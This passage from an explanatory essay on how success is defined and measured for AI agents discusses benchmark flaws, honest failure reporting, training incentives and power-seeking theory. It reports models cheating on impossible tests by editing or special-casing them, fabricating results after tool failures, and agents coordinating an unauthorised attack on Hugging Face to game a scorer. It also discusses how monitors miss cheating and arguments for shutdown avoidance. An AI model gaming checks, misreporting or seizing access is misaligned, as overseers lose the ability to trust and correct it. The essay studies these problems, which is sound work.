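The adjusted scores were still about 24 percentage points lower, on average, than the scores from the automatic tests. Roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some of these were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other code or did not solve the problem. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so later models may do better. METR points out that the models got one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would usually revise a fix after a review. Part of the gap is therefore due to the number of attempts rather than the quality of the tests.

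### Tests that reject good work

Tests can also make the opposite error and reject correct solutions. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the solution that didn't matter, and in 18.8% they checked for things the problem description had never mentioned. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

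One narrow test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the problem description, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. One of the wide tests came from a change that fixed three separate problems, although the description covered only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The clinic's test would be too narrow if it accepted the right part only in a blue box, and too wide if it also required the assistant to have the freezer repaired when the clinic had never mentioned the freezer.

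The 59.4% applies only to the problems that were difficult for o3, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. The flawed problems number about 82 out of 500, so at least 16% of the whole set is flawed. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5% to 10%. METR's maintainers seem to disagree with OpenAI, since they also looked at 31 fixes that had failed the tests and found valid ones for only one problem out of 27. But OpenAI's engineers checked whether a test could reject a correct solution, while the maintainers checked whether the particular solution it had rejected was correct. A flawed test may also reject a solution that is incorrect.

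A flawed test can also reward the wrong model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. For one of them, its written reasoning shows that it remembered a detail from the software's release notes that the tests required. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined had seen at least some of the problems or solutions in training. When tests contain unstated requirements, a model that remembers the original fix has an advantage over one that solves only the problem described.

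OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Reviewers working with AI agents identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers identified 249. This time, some tests rejected correct work and others passed incomplete fixes. The engineers found that tests with too little coverage were the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks. The best models had scored 80.3%. If all the broken tasks rejected correct work, an honest model with no inside knowledge could hardly score above 70%, so some of the passes must come from lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory.

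OpenAI has an interest in how people judge benchmarks its models compete on. But it published examples that anyone can check, and it had nothing obvious to gain from retracting its own advice.

### Human judges

People notice faults that automatic tests miss, but replacing the tests with human reviewers would introduce other errors. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written fixes that their own projects had accepted. Most of the rejected fixes were close to acceptable, which suggests that the reviewers disagreed mainly about minor details.

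Maintainers can accept changes that don't achieve their purpose. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes by coding agents that were meant to make programs run faster. Of 30 merged changes, nine gave no significant improvement or made the program slower on its main workload. The maintainers could have measured the speed, but few of the changes came with a speed test.

Whether work is accepted may also depend on who submits it. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 proposed code changes by people and AI agents, and found that the submitter's characteristics were the dominant factor in whether maintainers merged them. Programmers with a long record of accepted work probably write better code, so this doesn't prove prejudice. But it does mean that acceptance partly measures reputation, so METR was right to hide the authors' identities.

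Some tasks need a human judge. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update of METR's measurements, includes a task in which models design new evaluations and METR's researchers score them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The researchers considered none of the designs useful. No program could have made that judgement, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, so it is too early to let models do such judging.

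### One success in five, or five out of five

Suppose a system succeeds in 80% of its runs and the runs are independent. The chance of at least one success in five runs is

1 − (1 − 0.8)⁵ = 1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.9997

and the chance that all five succeed is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

A company could truthfully advertise the same system as almost certain to succeed or as likely to fail its customers. Which figure is useful depends on how much harm a failed run does and whether anyone can recognise a good one.

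Requiring at least one success is the right standard when failures do little harm and checking is easy, as in a search for a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. It is also right for a defender who worries about attackers, since an attacker may only need to get in once. For an assistant that orders parts every week with nobody watching, the clinic should ask how often all the orders succeed. The average of 80% is useful for planning costs, because if the clinic can repeat a failed order until it works, it will need 1.25 attempts per part on average.

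Repeated attempts also increase the chance that a weak test will pass bad work. Suppose a system never does the task properly, but the test passes its work one time in ten. Over five independent attempts, it has a 41% chance of passing at least once, since 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

Runs are rarely independent in practice. METR looked at tasks that take people from 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every run of every task, it would succeed at least once in five runs on 97% of the tasks, and in all five on 3%. If we assume even chances only on the mixed third and certain results on the others, those figures become about 66% and 34%. Retrying therefore helps much less than the simple formula predicts, but the model is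 much more dependable on the tasks it can do. A clinic would learn more from a list of the parts its assistant can reliably order than from an average success rate.

A long run of successes is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke into a simulated company network, built by the UK's AI Security Institute, in all 12 of its attempts. A system with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 about one time in twenty. The difference between 78% and 100% hardly matters to a defender, because either rate is alarming, but it would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to leave a system unsupervised for a year.

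METR gives a related reason for not publishing a 99% time horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. If 2% of the tests rejected all correct work, no model could score 99% overall without cheating.

Attempts cost money, so a fair report also includes the budget. Engadget gives a median of about 15 hours and $168 per run for the attack, while the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Success can also be measured without a pass mark, by how much improvement a given sum buys. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement and below which the agent achieves more.

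METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed, though it considers that figure very uncertain. It let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed at first to have made progress, and would have passed if any measured gain counted as success, but closer checking showed that their gains were random noise.

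### Judging the result or the way to it

An outcome-based success condition depends on the final state, while a process-based one depends on what the system did to reach it. The automatic tests in SWE-bench check outcomes. METR combines the two by having programs check the answer and reviewers check whether the model reached it by permitted means.

Outcome checks are easy to run and leave the system free to find a better method than its principal would have thought of. But they cover only what somebody thought to check. A check on the refrigerator would miss B's luck, C's forgery and the hospital. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that when OpenAI replayed coding tasks from its own employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something in about one task in 400 that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". Examples included sending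 sensitive data to unapproved services, and the code from such a task might still pass every test.

Process checks catch this, but a system can follow every rule and still achieve nothing. They can also reward the wrong thing if they prescribe the method too closely. The narrow tests in SWE-bench, for example, are meant to check the outcome but in effect require one way of reaching it. Someone also has to read the record, which takes far longer than checking whether a refrigerator is cold. The record may also be unreliable, since training can teach a system to hide its intentions, and METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI avoided training Sol against its written reasoning.

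Some success conditions need a process clause because of what the evaluator wants to know. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents can complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. It counts only tasks that agents complete on their own, because OpenAI is trying to find out how much of its research still requires people. A researcher who wanted only the results would also count a task finished with human help as a success.

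It is usually better to use both kinds of check and report them separately. An outcome check can show whether the system reached the goal, and a process check can show whether it stayed within the permitted means. A passes the process check but fails the outcome check, and C does the reverse. If the clinic combined the two results into a single mark, A and C might get the same score, even though A needs a payment account and C should not have access to one.

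### Can anyone write down everything they want?

The manager's six-part condition is still incomplete. It doesn't rule out an assistant that gets a discount by lying to the supplier, or one that sends the technician forty messages a day. The manager could exclude these too, but somebody would soon think of more cases. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, goals can change during the work, and people may disagree afterwards about whether it went well. In such cases, even a manager with unlimited patience couldn't write a full condition in advance, because some of the manager's goals haven't formed yet.

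Economists have studied the same difficulty in contracts between people. A contract is incomplete if it does not settle what the parties should do in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee every situation and writing terms for unlikely ones costs more than it is worth. Some terms would also be useless because no court could tell whether a party had kept them. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), arguing that contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. A person hired to move boxes knows not to knock over a vase, but a machine rewarded only for moving boxes lacks this knowledge unless somebody provides it.

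The usual reply to the problem of incompleteness is that a judge can fill the gaps afterwards. For example, a sensible person could condemn forgery, leaked data and invented results by asking what a reasonable user would strongly object to, even though that test lists none of them. Courts have long relied on similar standards, such as reasonable care. On this view, the manager can do without a complete condition if a competent judge has a general standard and can see the whole record.

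This is mostly right, but judging an action afterwards is too late to prevent permanent harm. Judges who know the outcome also tend to be kinder to decisions that ended well, as the heart operation experiment showed. Training can also require far more verdicts than people have time to give. Developers then use an automatic grader, which has the same gaps as its specification.

The manager should therefore write down in advance whatever would be hard to undo or tempting to excuse later, such as forged approvals and payments above a certain sum. A judge can assess the rest by a standard the manager has also set in advance. An assistant that notices a gap while working can ask about it, which takes less effort than a judgement afterwards and is fairer. But asking works only if somebody is there to answer, and at the clinic nobody signed the order that A had prepared.

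## What should a system do when it cannot succeed with the means it has?

On Monday, four days before the deadline, A found out that it could not pay for the part. An assistant in that position can report the problem, ask for the missing authority, do as much of the job as it can and say where it stopped, quietly do something easier, or break the payment rule. A combined a report with partial delivery by sending the manager an order ready to sign, while C broke the rule. Of these options, only forgery gets the part without the clinic's help. Whether the honest options succeed depends on what the manager does next, and so on what the manager knows.

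| What the assistant does | What the manager believes | What the manager will probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that it cannot pay | No part will come unless something changes | Pay, or move the vaccines |
| Asks for authority to spend $400 | The part will come if the clinic agrees | Agree or refuse |
| Prepares the order and says it is unpaid | Only a signature is missing | Sign |
| Asks a supplier for a price and says the part is "in hand" | The part is coming | Nothing until Friday |
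| Forges an approval | The part is coming and somebody approved it | Trust the assistant with larger orders |

On Monday the manager can still sign the order, borrow a part or find another refrigerator, but by Friday evening it is too late. An assistant that says the part is "in hand" therefore does more damage than one that admits it has failed, although neither delivers anything. Forgery does harm even when the part arrives, because the manager never learns that the assistant needs a way to pay, and the next order will meet the same obstacle.

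A report also has to give the right reason for the failure. If A had blamed a clinic policy against buying parts online, the manager might have spent Tuesday arguing about a policy that does not exist. Asking for means is often better than only reporting that they are missing, because the manager can answer yes or no, but the size of the request matters. A needed at most $400 for one order. If it had asked for unrestricted use of the clinic's bank account, the manager would have had to weigh a much larger risk and might reasonably have refused.

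### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, says that if Claude helps with a task, wholly or in part, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. It should not "sandbag", or deliberately do worse work while implying that this is the best it can do. Claude may decline without giving its reasons, but it may not hide that it is declining. The passage is mainly about a model that chooses not to help, but the same rule would forbid an assistant that could not order the part from implying that it had. Askell and colleagues write that the constitution plays a crucial role in training, so Anthropic intends it to shape the model's habits as well as to inform the public.

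OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, distinguishes misunderstanding a task from carrying it out badly (OpenAI, 2025, October version). To avoid misunderstandings, the assistant should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. To limit the harm from bad execution, it should control side effects, express uncertainty and stay within bounds. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an agent with incomplete instructions should fill in the details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world.

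An assistant that follows these norms still has to distinguish details it can decide itself from limits on its authority. At the clinic, A was right not to ask which supplier to use, but who may approve a payment is not A's decision. The same applies to resources and influence beyond the task. An assistant may ask for a payment account, but it oversteps its authority if it opens one in the clinic's name without asking, however useful the account would be.

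### Tests that no honest program can pass

Written norms only describe what developers want, so researchers have built tasks with no honest solution to see what models do. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes programming problems that come with automatic tests and alters the tests to contradict the instructions. For example, a model might have to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but one test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. The "one-off" version changes one expected answer, while the "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it.

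Researchers gave eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen family problems from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming exercises. They told the models to follow the written description, not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. Any model that passed must have cheated, because passing required breaking these instructions.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench problems and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3 each cheated on about half of the conflicting SWE-bench problems. Some models edited the tests. Others left the tests alone, as instructed, but defeated the purpose of their instructions by writing programs that recognised a test and returned the answer needed to pass, or that redefined "equal" so that every comparison came out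 true.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently, though GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests suggests the problem persists. The figures also don't measure how often the models were honest, because a model that didn't cheat may have clearly explained that the test was faulty or may have just used up its ten permitted submissions.

Small changes in their instructions strongly affected how often the models cheated. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% of the time under a strict one that told it to stop and explain any faulty test. The strict prompt helped much less on the conflicting SWE-bench problems, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54%. When Zhong and colleagues let the models end a run by flagging the problem for a human, GPT-5's rate fell further, to 9%. The rate for o3 fell from 49% to 12%,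 but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating but made the models worse at the ordinary, solvable problems.

### When a tool is missing

A's problem was more like a missing tool than a faulty test. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) created such cases automatically. They had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 solve tasks from four existing benchmarks, then removed the tools that appeared in every successful run. This produced 1,036 tasks. People checked 283 of them and found that more than 94% were impossible.

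Nine models had to judge, before starting, whether each task was feasible and answer "STOP" if it was not. The false continue rate is the share of impossible tasks that a model went ahead with. The table compares this rate with the same model's success on the original tasks, averaged over the four benchmarks.

| Model | Success on original tasks | False continue rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% |
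| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the most tasks but went ahead with more than half of the impossible ones. Being good at a task evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will notice when it can't do it. The models did worst in simulated retail and airline service, where one of them went ahead with 99.1% of the impossible tasks, perhaps because the missing step comes late in a long conversation. Having one model plan and another carry out the plan reduced the average false continue rate, the share of impossible tasks that models went ahead with, from 54.6% to 17.5%.

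Continuing with an impossible task is not dishonest in itself. A model that wrongly continues may still report the failure at the end, in which case it has wasted only time and money. Cheng and colleagues describe a payment task much like A's, in which stopping early cost less than a tenth as much as continuing.

### When a tool returns nothing useful

Honesty is harder when the tool exists but fails. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked models for facts that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance or a product's stock, and made sure the tool never supplied them. They counted a response as dishonest if the model presented an unsupported value without a warning, or declined but gave a false reason. For example, "I am not able to access account balances" is a false reason if the model could call a balance tool but got garbage back.

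The main model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, responded dishonestly in 14.1% of 688 cases. Most of the other responses were honest reports, and some were answers with warnings attached. The rate of dishonesty depended almost entirely on whether the tool signalled its failure. When the tool returned an error or timed out, the model was never dishonest under the same instructions. When it returned an "ok" status with the value blacked out, 45.3% of responses were dishonest. Three other models followed the same pattern. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes a similar result. Agents invented answers in up to 38% of cases when a failing tool returned partial data, but reported honestly when the tool refused outright. The kind of fault mattered more than the model.

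The clinic could expect an honest report from the assistant if its ordering system replied "payment refused". But if the ordering system replied "order received" and left the payment field blank, the assistant might well tell the manager that the part was on its way.

Sethi and colleagues also reduced dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87% by adding one sentence that required the model to write whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before it answered. With this change, 92 cases improved and one got worse. None of the nine commercial and open-source agent frameworks they examined included instructions for what the model should do when a tool failed. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 100 blocked tasks and six models, similarly found that models made far fewer false claims of success when they had to follow a structured reporting policy.

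Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old and fairly small model, and a larger model from the same family did most of the judging, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems. But the remedy, like the option of flagging a problem for a human, gives the model a recognised way to finish without an answer. A form with boxes for "ordered" and "not ordered, because" would give the clinic the same option.

### The Hugging Face incident

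In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents faced impossible tasks at once. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks a model to break into a target program through one specified weakness. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions made clear that no other route would count. But the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI's technical report found that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, had never been solved by any model. If both figures are right, models must have solved some tasks by a forbidden route.

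About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They had no authority to do this, and METR found that they recognised it as outside the scope of their tasks. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and they seem to have attacked the company mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, METR classed 97 as interested in information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as looking for solutions or records of other attempts. An agent could have more than one motive.

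The agents had already worked out how to produce answers the scorer would accept. They did not submit these answers because they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting them.

There are reasons to be cautious about this account. METR had to use AI agents to read most of the records, and did not check the classification of motives in detail. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and they lacked the safeguards that customers' agents have. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could cut the rate of such break-ins by more than 99%.

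The impossible tasks still seem to have mattered a great deal. No model had solved 22% of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An agent that stopped and explained why its target was unbreakable would have failed the task but told OpenAI something useful about the benchmark. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up, and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) it called their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

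### How training can favour forgery

Suppose a developer trains an assistant on an order that nobody can complete honestly. A delivered part earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. In 100 attempts, the assistant reports the problem 98 times and forges an approval twice, and both forgeries succeed. The average reward is 0.02. Many training methods make an action more or less likely according to how far its reward is from the average:

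forged approval: 1 − 0.02 = +0.98

honest report: 0 − 0.02 = −0.02

Training therefore strongly reinforces each forgery and slightly discourages each honest report. If the assistant had never forged anything, every attempt would have earned the average reward, and the assistant would have learned nothing from the order. An impossible task can therefore be harmless in training until one attempt cheats.

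OpenAI found cases like this when it reviewed its training records. In one, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but the page had no option for setting it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a positive reward. This kind of behaviour became more common over one of the training runs behind the main model in the Hugging Face incident. The increase matches what the calculation predicts, though it doesn't prove that the rewards caused it. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but it trains on so many that it can't easily ensure that each has a legitimate solution. It also points out that developers often want an agent to find a shortcut, which makes it hard to decide which shortcuts to punish.

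The obvious remedy is to catch the forgeries, but it isn't enough to give them no reward. If a monitor catches a share d of them, forging still earns 1 − d on average, which is more than the 0 for an honest report. If each caught forgery costs 1, the average becomes

(1 − d) − d = 1 − 2d

and forging stops paying once the monitor catches more than half. Zhong and colleagues' monitors caught 42% to 65% of the cheating on their altered SWE-bench problems. At 42%, forging would still earn 0.16. The developer needs a better monitor, a heavier penalty or a reward for honest reports. A reward of 0.2 would be enough here. Relying on the monitor alone is risky because, as earlier research on written reasoning suggests, a model under that pressure may learn to hide its cheating.

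### Would models learn to give up?

Rewarding reports of failure can teach an assistant to give up on many tasks that people would like it to try. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0.2 for reporting failure. If the assistant has a 15% chance of completing a difficult task and can't tell whether it has succeeded, an attempt earns 0.15 on average, which is less than it would get by reporting failure immediately. It would learn to give up on every task with less than a 20% chance of success.

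The danger is smaller if the assistant can recognise a failed attempt and report it afterwards. An attempt then earns

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.32

so it is worth making unless the effort itself costs more than 0.12. Early surrender is therefore most likely when a system can't check its own work, or when the developer penalises it heavily for taking time.

The best evidence so far is fairly reassuring. When Zhong and colleagues let models flag a problem and stop, performance on the ordinary problems fell only a little. However, they offered this option in the instructions and did not train the models to use it. Training that rewards thousands of such reports could have a stronger effect.

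Persistence can also increase cheating. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average success rate on ordinary SWE-bench problems from 80% to 83%, but it raised cheating on the conflicting versions from 33% to 38%. Whether the extra submissions are worth allowing depends on how many of a system's real tasks are impossible and how much harm its cheating does. OpenAI still regards persistence as crucial for complex work. After the incident, it plans to train models to be more honest about their actions, capabilities, uncertainty and possible failures, without making them less persistent.

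Developers can guard against models giving up too early by measuring how often they stop on tasks they could have done, as well as how often they continue on impossible ones. The false continue rate alone is not enough, because a model that answered "STOP" to everything would have a rate of zero. Cheng and colleagues' tasks would suit measuring both well, because each impossible task has a solvable version with the tool still available.

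Another check is to have a second system test the claim that a task is impossible. In *CURA* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer, the planning model is warned that some tasks may need software or hardware that doesn't exist. If it suspects this, it should say so at the start, but it must still write the best plan it can. A separate agent then attempts the plan and confirms that the task is infeasible only if the attempt can't succeed. This uses some computing on impossible tasks, but it prevents the system from abandoning a feasible task because the planning model's suspicion was wrong.

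During training, a developer could also withhold the reward for claiming that a task is impossible if any other attempt at the same task succeeded honestly. This would catch many lazy reports but miss false claims about tasks that are merely too hard for the current model, since 100 failures don't rule out success on the next attempt.

A's report would do well under such a scheme. It gave the true reason on the day A discovered it, left the manager needing only a signature for the task to succeed, and made a claim that anyone could check in the account permissions.

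## Does defining success by outcomes give a system reason to seek resources and influence?

A reported honestly that it could not pay. But an assistant that the clinic judges only by whether parts arrive has a reason to prevent that problem. It could open a payment account before anything breaks, or persuade the manager to let it approve small orders. It doesn't have to be greedy to do this, because the account, like a supplier's phone number, makes parts easier to get.

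Some researchers think this reasoning applies to almost any goal and would make a very capable system dangerous. Critics reply that it proves much less than it seems to.

### From goals to means

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) makes an early version of the argument. It claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", which are tendencies they will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because they would help with almost any goal, and its own goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts. Omohundro predicts that it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

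The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in 2012 and called it instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. Bostrom argued that some instrumental goals would be useful across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

The argument is that a system whose success is defined by outcomes chooses whichever action it expects to lead to the best outcome. Most outcomes are easier to reach with more money, time, information or influence, so the system will often choose actions that gain these things.

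Suppose an order has a 50% chance of arriving when somebody else must sign it and a 90% chance when the assistant can pay. An account has no value in itself, but opening one adds 40 percentage points to the chance that each later order arrives. Control of the clinic's repair budget might add another five points, and a say in which customers the supplier serves first might add two more. The gains shrink, but the goal of delivering parts doesn't specify how much resources and influence are enough. The assistant will stop only if the drawbacks of acquiring more outweigh the gains by its own measure, or if it chooses actions by some other standard, such as whether the manager has authorised them.

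### Counting the rooms

Omohundro's argument is informal, and some researchers suspected that he was only projecting human ambition onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to show mathematically that the tendency to seek power could arise without human-like instincts.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two corridors. The left one leads to one room and the right one leads to three, and the agent will stay forever in whichever room it enters. Only the rooms matter to it, and we draw each room's value independently from the same distribution, such as the uniform distribution from 0 to 1. Each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the best, so an agent that always goes to the best room will turn right with probability 3/4, even though nobody gave it a preference for having more rooms to choose from.

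The right-hand corridor is also better on average. The left room has an average value of 1/2, while the best of three rooms has an average value of 3/4. Turner and colleagues define power as an average of this kind. It is the value an agent can attain from a given state if it acts as well as possible, averaged over a distribution of goals:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the greatest total reward the agent can collect from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can no longer change it. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the example, the left corridor has a power of 1/2 and the right corridor has a power of 3/4. An action counts as power-seeking if it leads to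 states with more power than the alternative would.

The agent has a reason to prefer the right-hand corridor only if it looks ahead. If it cared only about its next step, it would compare the corridors and ignore the rooms behind them.

The result doesn't depend on drawing the values at random. Any four different values can go into the four rooms in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the highest value on the right. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Roughly, suppose the futures open to an agent after one action include a copy of those open after another, and the agent can't reach either set any other way. Then the first action is best for at least as many rearrangements of any goal as the second.

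Being switched off is like entering the single room, because the agent can't leave that state, whereas staying on usually leads to many others. Turner and colleagues show that, for most goals, an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run does best to avoid such a state. In the video game Pac-Man, their example, the game ends on one fixed screen when a ghost catches the player, but a surviving player can still reach thousands of other lasting patterns of play. Survival is therefore the better choice under most scoring rules, including ones that look nothing like the game's real rule.

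Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They say that nobody yet formally understands when seeking power in their sense takes power away from other agents.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about optimal policies, meaning plans that no other plan could beat. It also assumes a finite world that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks don't fit this assumption and that even superhuman systems rarely act optimally, but they expect their main conclusions to carry over.

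Training produces only some of the behaviour that would earn reward. The model that kept picking up a useless key in a maze was following a habit, and a similar system might habitually leave bank accounts alone, however much an account would help. Omohundro expects such habits to disappear as systems improve themselves. He gives the example of an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes fuel travelling in circles. He argues that a self-improving system would have reason to remove every such flaw and would end up behaving like the ideal maximiser of economic theory. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes such a maximiser in his proofs but is sceptical of arguments that every sufficiently optimised agent must become one.

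The other assumption is about what "most goals" means. The theorem counts every rearrangement of a goal equally, but developers don't choose goals by shuffling values. The philosopher David Thorstad imagines that he can either help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, he has one good deed and three crimes to choose from. By the arithmetic of the four rooms, three-quarters of the rearrangements of these values would make some crime his best option. But nobody would conclude that he was lucky not to become a criminal, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the same is true of an intelligent system with reasonable, if imperfect, training.

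Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The disagreement is therefore about how accurately training can instil a goal, which we can't settle by counting rearrangements.

Thorstad also objects that the count depends on how we divide up the world. Suppose we treat the left-hand room in the example as five rooms that differ only in the colour of the carpet. If we draw a separate value for each, the best of the eight rooms is on the left with probability 5/8, and the agent will usually turn left. Thorstad gives a larger version of this example, a network of harmless states called Dreamland, where an agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. By the theorem's logic, most agents should prefer Dreamland to the rest of the world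 if it is large enough. If so, developers could solve the problem by telling their systems about Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would not have this preference, because counting one sheep is much like counting another, then the number of states is a poor guide to how an agent will behave when it faces shutdown.

The objection works against the bare count, but not against a more modest argument. A payment account lets a system affect things that matter to many goals, such as whether the clinic has a working refrigerator, while the colour of a carpet matters to few. This argument depends on what resources can actually do, so it is closer to Omohundro's version than to a theorem about every possible goal.

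### Useful is not the same as pursued

Thorstad separates three claims that statements of instrumental convergence often conflate: that power would help to achieve many goals, that many intelligent agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future. Only the third claim would support the fear of an existential catastrophe.

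Each claim is stronger than the one before. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals can find a resource useful and still decide against getting it because doing so would set back its other goals too much. The same is true of an assistant that values both delivering parts and staying within its authority. The account would help it deliver parts, but opening one without permission would exceed its authority.

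In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow reaches a similarly limited conclusion by asking how rational agents with randomly selected desires would choose. He finds that they would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving their desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open but doubts that it would lead an agent to disempower people. A world without independent people may offer fewer options, because it has fewer agents to deal with. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the bias towards preserving one's desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's case requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and questions whether the existing accounts can support its dangerous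 conclusions.

One agent can gain power without reducing another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking for it. Each has complete power over the pizza without having taken it from the others. Once people want different toppings and insist on them, one person's power limits another's. At the clinic, giving the assistant an account with a $400 limit barely reduces the manager's control, but letting it overrule the manager on payments would take control away.

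### What survives the objections

Tarsney tries to defend what is right in the original idea without relying, as Turner and colleagues do, on rewards that add up over time. He measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. He considers agents about whose goals we know almost nothing, except that they aren't indifferent to everything. If one situation offers everything that another offers and more, an agent picked at random is more likely to choose the first. If the first situation extends what is possible in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

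Gallow had complained that some definitions of power make this trivial, since an ability that costs nothing is bound to be useful. Tarsney accepts that his first results are simple but points out that they imply something about risk, because an agent may pay to get power. Suppose the agent in the corridors has to choose before it learns what the rooms are worth, and turning right carries some chance p of a worthless outcome. Turning right is still better on average if

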